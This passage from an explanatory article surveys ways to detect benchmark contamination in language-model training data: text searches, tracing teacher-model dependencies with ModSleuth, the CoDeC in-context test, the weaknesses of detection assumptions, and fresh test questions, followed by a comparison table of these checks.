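The accuracy of such a search is harder to predict. NVIDIA's test measured how well its pipeline recognised altered test questions, but not how well it recognised worked solutions inside other tasks. A passage from the middle of a solution may mention 168 rolls and 104 rolls without stating the problem. Developers could measure recall by planting reworded test problems and solutions in ordinary completions, then counting how many the search finds. They would also need to decide how to treat common programming functions, which can match a test solution without being leaks.

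### Tracing the teachers

Searching the text can't identify a contaminated teacher model if its answers never mention the test. To identify one, a developer needs to know which models wrote the data and, ideally, what those models were trained on.

A project that generates no answers of its own can still train on answers from many models. Chang and colleagues took all their fine-tuning data from public datasets as released. They list at least a dozen models used to make those datasets, including several versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Each of these models had its own training data, some of it written by other models.

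*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, a system that tries to trace such chains automatically. It uses the coding agent Claude Code to read official reports, model and dataset descriptions, and program code. It records which models and datasets contributed to a release, with a supporting passage for each link, then does the same for each of those models and datasets. Another Claude model checked the links against the sources.

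For four releases (Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3), the system found 1,060 dependencies that passed this check. Another AI system given a single prompt found 314 at best. Some chains were eight steps long. Adhikesaven and colleagues had first tried to trace the links by hand, but many hours of expert work on a single model did not produce a reasonably complete list.

The chains reveal teachers that a reader could easily miss. The main text of the DR Tulu paper attributes its training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix mentions data from a system called ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Someone who had read only the main text would have no reason to suspect DR Tulu if they learned that this Claude model had memorised a benchmark. Some of the links that ModSleuth found were new even to the models' developers.

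ModSleuth also found many benchmarks on both sides of the process:

| Benchmark | Links to training | Links to evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43 | 25 |
| MATH | 30 | 31 |
| IFEval | 18 | 27 |
| MMLU | 14 | 39 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 2 |
| GPQA | 9 | 45 |

These links do not measure how many test questions leaked. GSM8K and MATH have official training sets, which developers may use without seeing the test questions. Olmo 3 is a less clear case. Some of its reinforcement-learning prompts use constraints sampled from IFEval, and its developers also report its IFEval score. A model can be trained on the exact constraints used in a test even if its training data contains no full test prompt.

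Developers can also use records of origin to filter source material before a teacher writes anything. Ovadia and colleagues removed descriptions of software flaws from their source material if the same flaws appeared in either of two parts of CTI-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. They also removed code linked to the software fixes in another benchmark, PrimeVul. The teacher then could not paraphrase those records into versions that an n-gram search might miss. Nemotron-Cascade excluded fine-tuning examples from any software project used in SWE-bench Verified. Excluding whole projects discards more legitimate data than removing individual matches, and it doesn't prevent a teacher from writing test content from memory.

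The main weakness of a dependency record is that it relies on disclosure. ModSleuth finds only the dependencies that developers have declared, so Adhikesaven and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound. A chain also often ends at a commercial model whose training data is secret. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) found that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed its training data.

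A record of which teacher wrote each completion is useful even when the teacher's own training data is unknown. If the teacher came out before the test did, it cannot have trained on the test. The record may also show that the teacher and student share a base model, the case in which hidden transfer seems most likely. A developer who suspects a problem can train a second student on a clean teacher's answers and compare the two students. Keeping the record takes little effort if the developer saves the teacher's name and version with each completion, but reconstructing it years later takes much more.

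### Testing the finished model with CoDeC

People outside the company usually have neither the training data nor a full record of the teacher models, but they may still be able to test the trained model. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CoDeC, which NVIDIA used when choosing benchmarks for the Nemotron 3.5 search.

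The method relies on how a model reacts to examples. If a model has never seen a benchmark, reading one of its items usually makes the next item easier to predict, because the model picks up the style and format. If it has memorised the benchmark, another item gives it little new information and may disrupt its recall. CoDeC measures this as follows:

1. It records how probable the model finds the text of a test item, such as the baker problem.
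2. It puts one or more other items from the same benchmark in front of the text and measures the probability again.
3. It repeats this for every item and reports the share for which the extra items lowered the probability.

Let $\ell(x)$ be the average log-probability of the tokens in item $x$, and $\ell(x \mid C)$ the same average when other items $C$ come first. For a benchmark of $N$ items,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\ell(x_i \mid C_i) < \ell(x_i)\,\big]$$

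where the bracket counts 1 if the probability fell and 0 if it did not. The test needs only two passes through the model per item, and about 100 items give a stable score. It does require access to the token probabilities, which rules out some commercial models.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data, comparing datasets the models had trained on with datasets published later. The scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.9%, meaning a dataset from training almost always scored higher than an unseen one. The best of three older methods reached 89.6%.

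Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some scored as high as 60%. The researchers treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. They also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, since an unusually high score for one model is suspicious too.

### Related data, diluted data and masked prompts

When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on fragments of MMLU questions or otherwise altered versions, its CoDeC score on the original MMLU rose sharply. They argue that CoDeC can therefore detect training on rephrased or closely related synthetic data, which an n-gram search would miss.

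This sensitivity makes a high score harder to interpret. A model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also got high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had not been trained on. CoDeC therefore seems to detect familiarity with a type of text as well as memory of particular items. A model trained on GSM8K's official training set might get a high score for the test set without having been trained on any test problems. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score does not prove that the benchmark was in the training data. Training on other question-and-answer benchmarks raised the MMLU score only slightly, so not all similar training data produces a high score.

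A small leak may be hard to detect. Suppose that extra items lower the probability of 95% of memorised questions and 15% of unseen ones. If 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked, the score is

$$0.2 \times 95\% + 0.8 \times 15\% = 31\%$$

which is within the range for unseen datasets. The real score could be higher, since training on some of the questions also makes the others more familiar.

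CoDeC may also work less well after supervised fine-tuning. It measures how well the student predicts the text of a test item, but with prompt masking, the student does not learn to predict the prompt. CoDeC may therefore be less sensitive to a test question that appears only in prompts than to one in a completion. It might entirely miss contamination that comes through the teacher. A student trained only on problems about trains and fences has not been trained to predict the baker problem's wording, even if the teacher has somehow passed on the answer. Testing CoDeC on students trained with masked prompts, and on students of contaminated teachers, would show whether these concerns are justified.

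### The assumptions behind detection methods

Other methods for finding test content in a trained model have often looked more reliable than they were. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and identified eight kinds of assumption behind the methods. These include the assumptions that a model gives higher probabilities to texts it has seen, that it can continue such texts word for word, and that its responses to a familiar question vary less than usual.

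Each of these checks can fail. A model may assign high probability to a simple sentence it has never seen. Exact recall usually requires many repetitions in training, so a model can benefit from a test question without being able to recite it. Responses to multiple-choice questions vary little whether or not the model has seen the questions.

Fu and colleagues tested three of the eight assumptions by trying to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. On pretraining data, methods based on these assumptions could perform about as badly as random guessing. The methods also failed easily when the seen and unseen texts differed in other ways. For example, if all the seen texts are old encyclopedia articles and all the unseen ones are recent news, a method can appear to detect training when it is only detecting differences in date or style.

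The review predates the CoDeC paper, and its experiments concern single texts, whereas CoDeC assesses whole datasets. But the review's warning about unlike texts also applies to the 99.9% figure. The seen datasets were parts of large pretraining collections, such as scientific papers, and the unseen ones included later benchmarks, news and websites. Some of the separation could come from these differences.

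Zawalski and colleagues have better evidence from experiments that keep the dataset the same. When they fine-tuned four models on datasets, including some the models had not seen before, the CoDeC scores consistently rose above 90%. They also followed OLMo 7B through its pretraining. All datasets started near 50%, because the untrained model reacted at random. The scores for training datasets rose sharply within the first 2% of training, while those for unseen datasets settled close to their final levels. These results are good evidence that CoDeC detects heavy exposure to a dataset, but weaker evidence that it would detect a few hundred test questions scattered among a million fine-tuning examples.

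### Writing new questions

A developer can test the model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the benchmark's. If leaked questions have inflated the benchmark score, the model should do worse on the new ones. This works whether the test content came from a prompt, a completion or a teacher model, so the developer doesn't need to know how it leaked. Ovadia and colleagues recommend benchmarks with private questions or questions from after a cut-off date, because their own filters cannot rule out paraphrased test content.

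The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange. A reference model that cannot have seen either set helps to correct for differences. If $M$ is the score of the model under test and $R$ that of the reference model,

$$\text{inflation} \approx (M_{\text{old}} - M_{\text{new}}) - (R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose a model scores 68% on the old questions and 58% on the new ones, while the reference model scores 62% and 59%. The new questions seem to be about three points harder, so the model's score on the old questions is probably inflated by about seven points. A model released before the old test appeared is a safe reference if it is good enough for its scores to be informative.

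Detecting small leaks takes many questions. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions and scores near 60%, the gap between one model's two scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and uncertainty about the reference model adds to this. Such a test could detect eight points of inflation but could easily miss two.

Rewording the old questions takes less work, but it tests for something narrower. Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, reports that accuracy on MMLU fell from 82% to 64% after GPT-4 reworded the questions. Without a comparison model that had not trained on the questions, the drop could mean that the new wording was harder or less clear. A model that had trained on reworded questions might also do well on both versions.

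Even testing on entirely new questions can miss a broader kind of specialisation. After Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half of the MuSR mysteries, it improved just as much on the other half. It would probably do equally well on new mysteries written in the same way, so comparing its scores on the old and new mysteries would show no gap. The score would still be a valid measure of skill at such mysteries, but it would be misleading as a measure of reasoning in general. Testing that would require new questions of a different kind.

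New questions also lose their value once they are public, or once a developer stores them after an evaluation and trains on them. Keeping them private delays this, but then other researchers cannot check them for errors.

The next table compares these checks and the two kinds of prompt-only check across the four ways test content can get into the training data. "All turns" means the whole conversation, including completions and tool output.

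| Check | Copied question | Reworded question | Test material in the answer | Contaminated teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams, prompts only | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Embeddings and judge, prompts only | Yes | Usually | Only if the prompt implies it | No |
| N-grams, all turns | Yes | Rarely | Copies only | Only if it recites the test |
| Embeddings and judge, all turns | Yes | Usually | Probably, but recall is unknown | Only if it recites the test |
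| Records of sources and teachers | If a source is known to contain the test | If a source is known to contain the test | If a source is known to contain the test | Gives grounds for suspicion |
| CoDeC | After heavy exposure | After heavy exposure | After heavy exposure | Probably not |
| New test questions | If the inflation is large enough | If the inflation is large enough | If the inflation is large enough | If the inflation is large enough |
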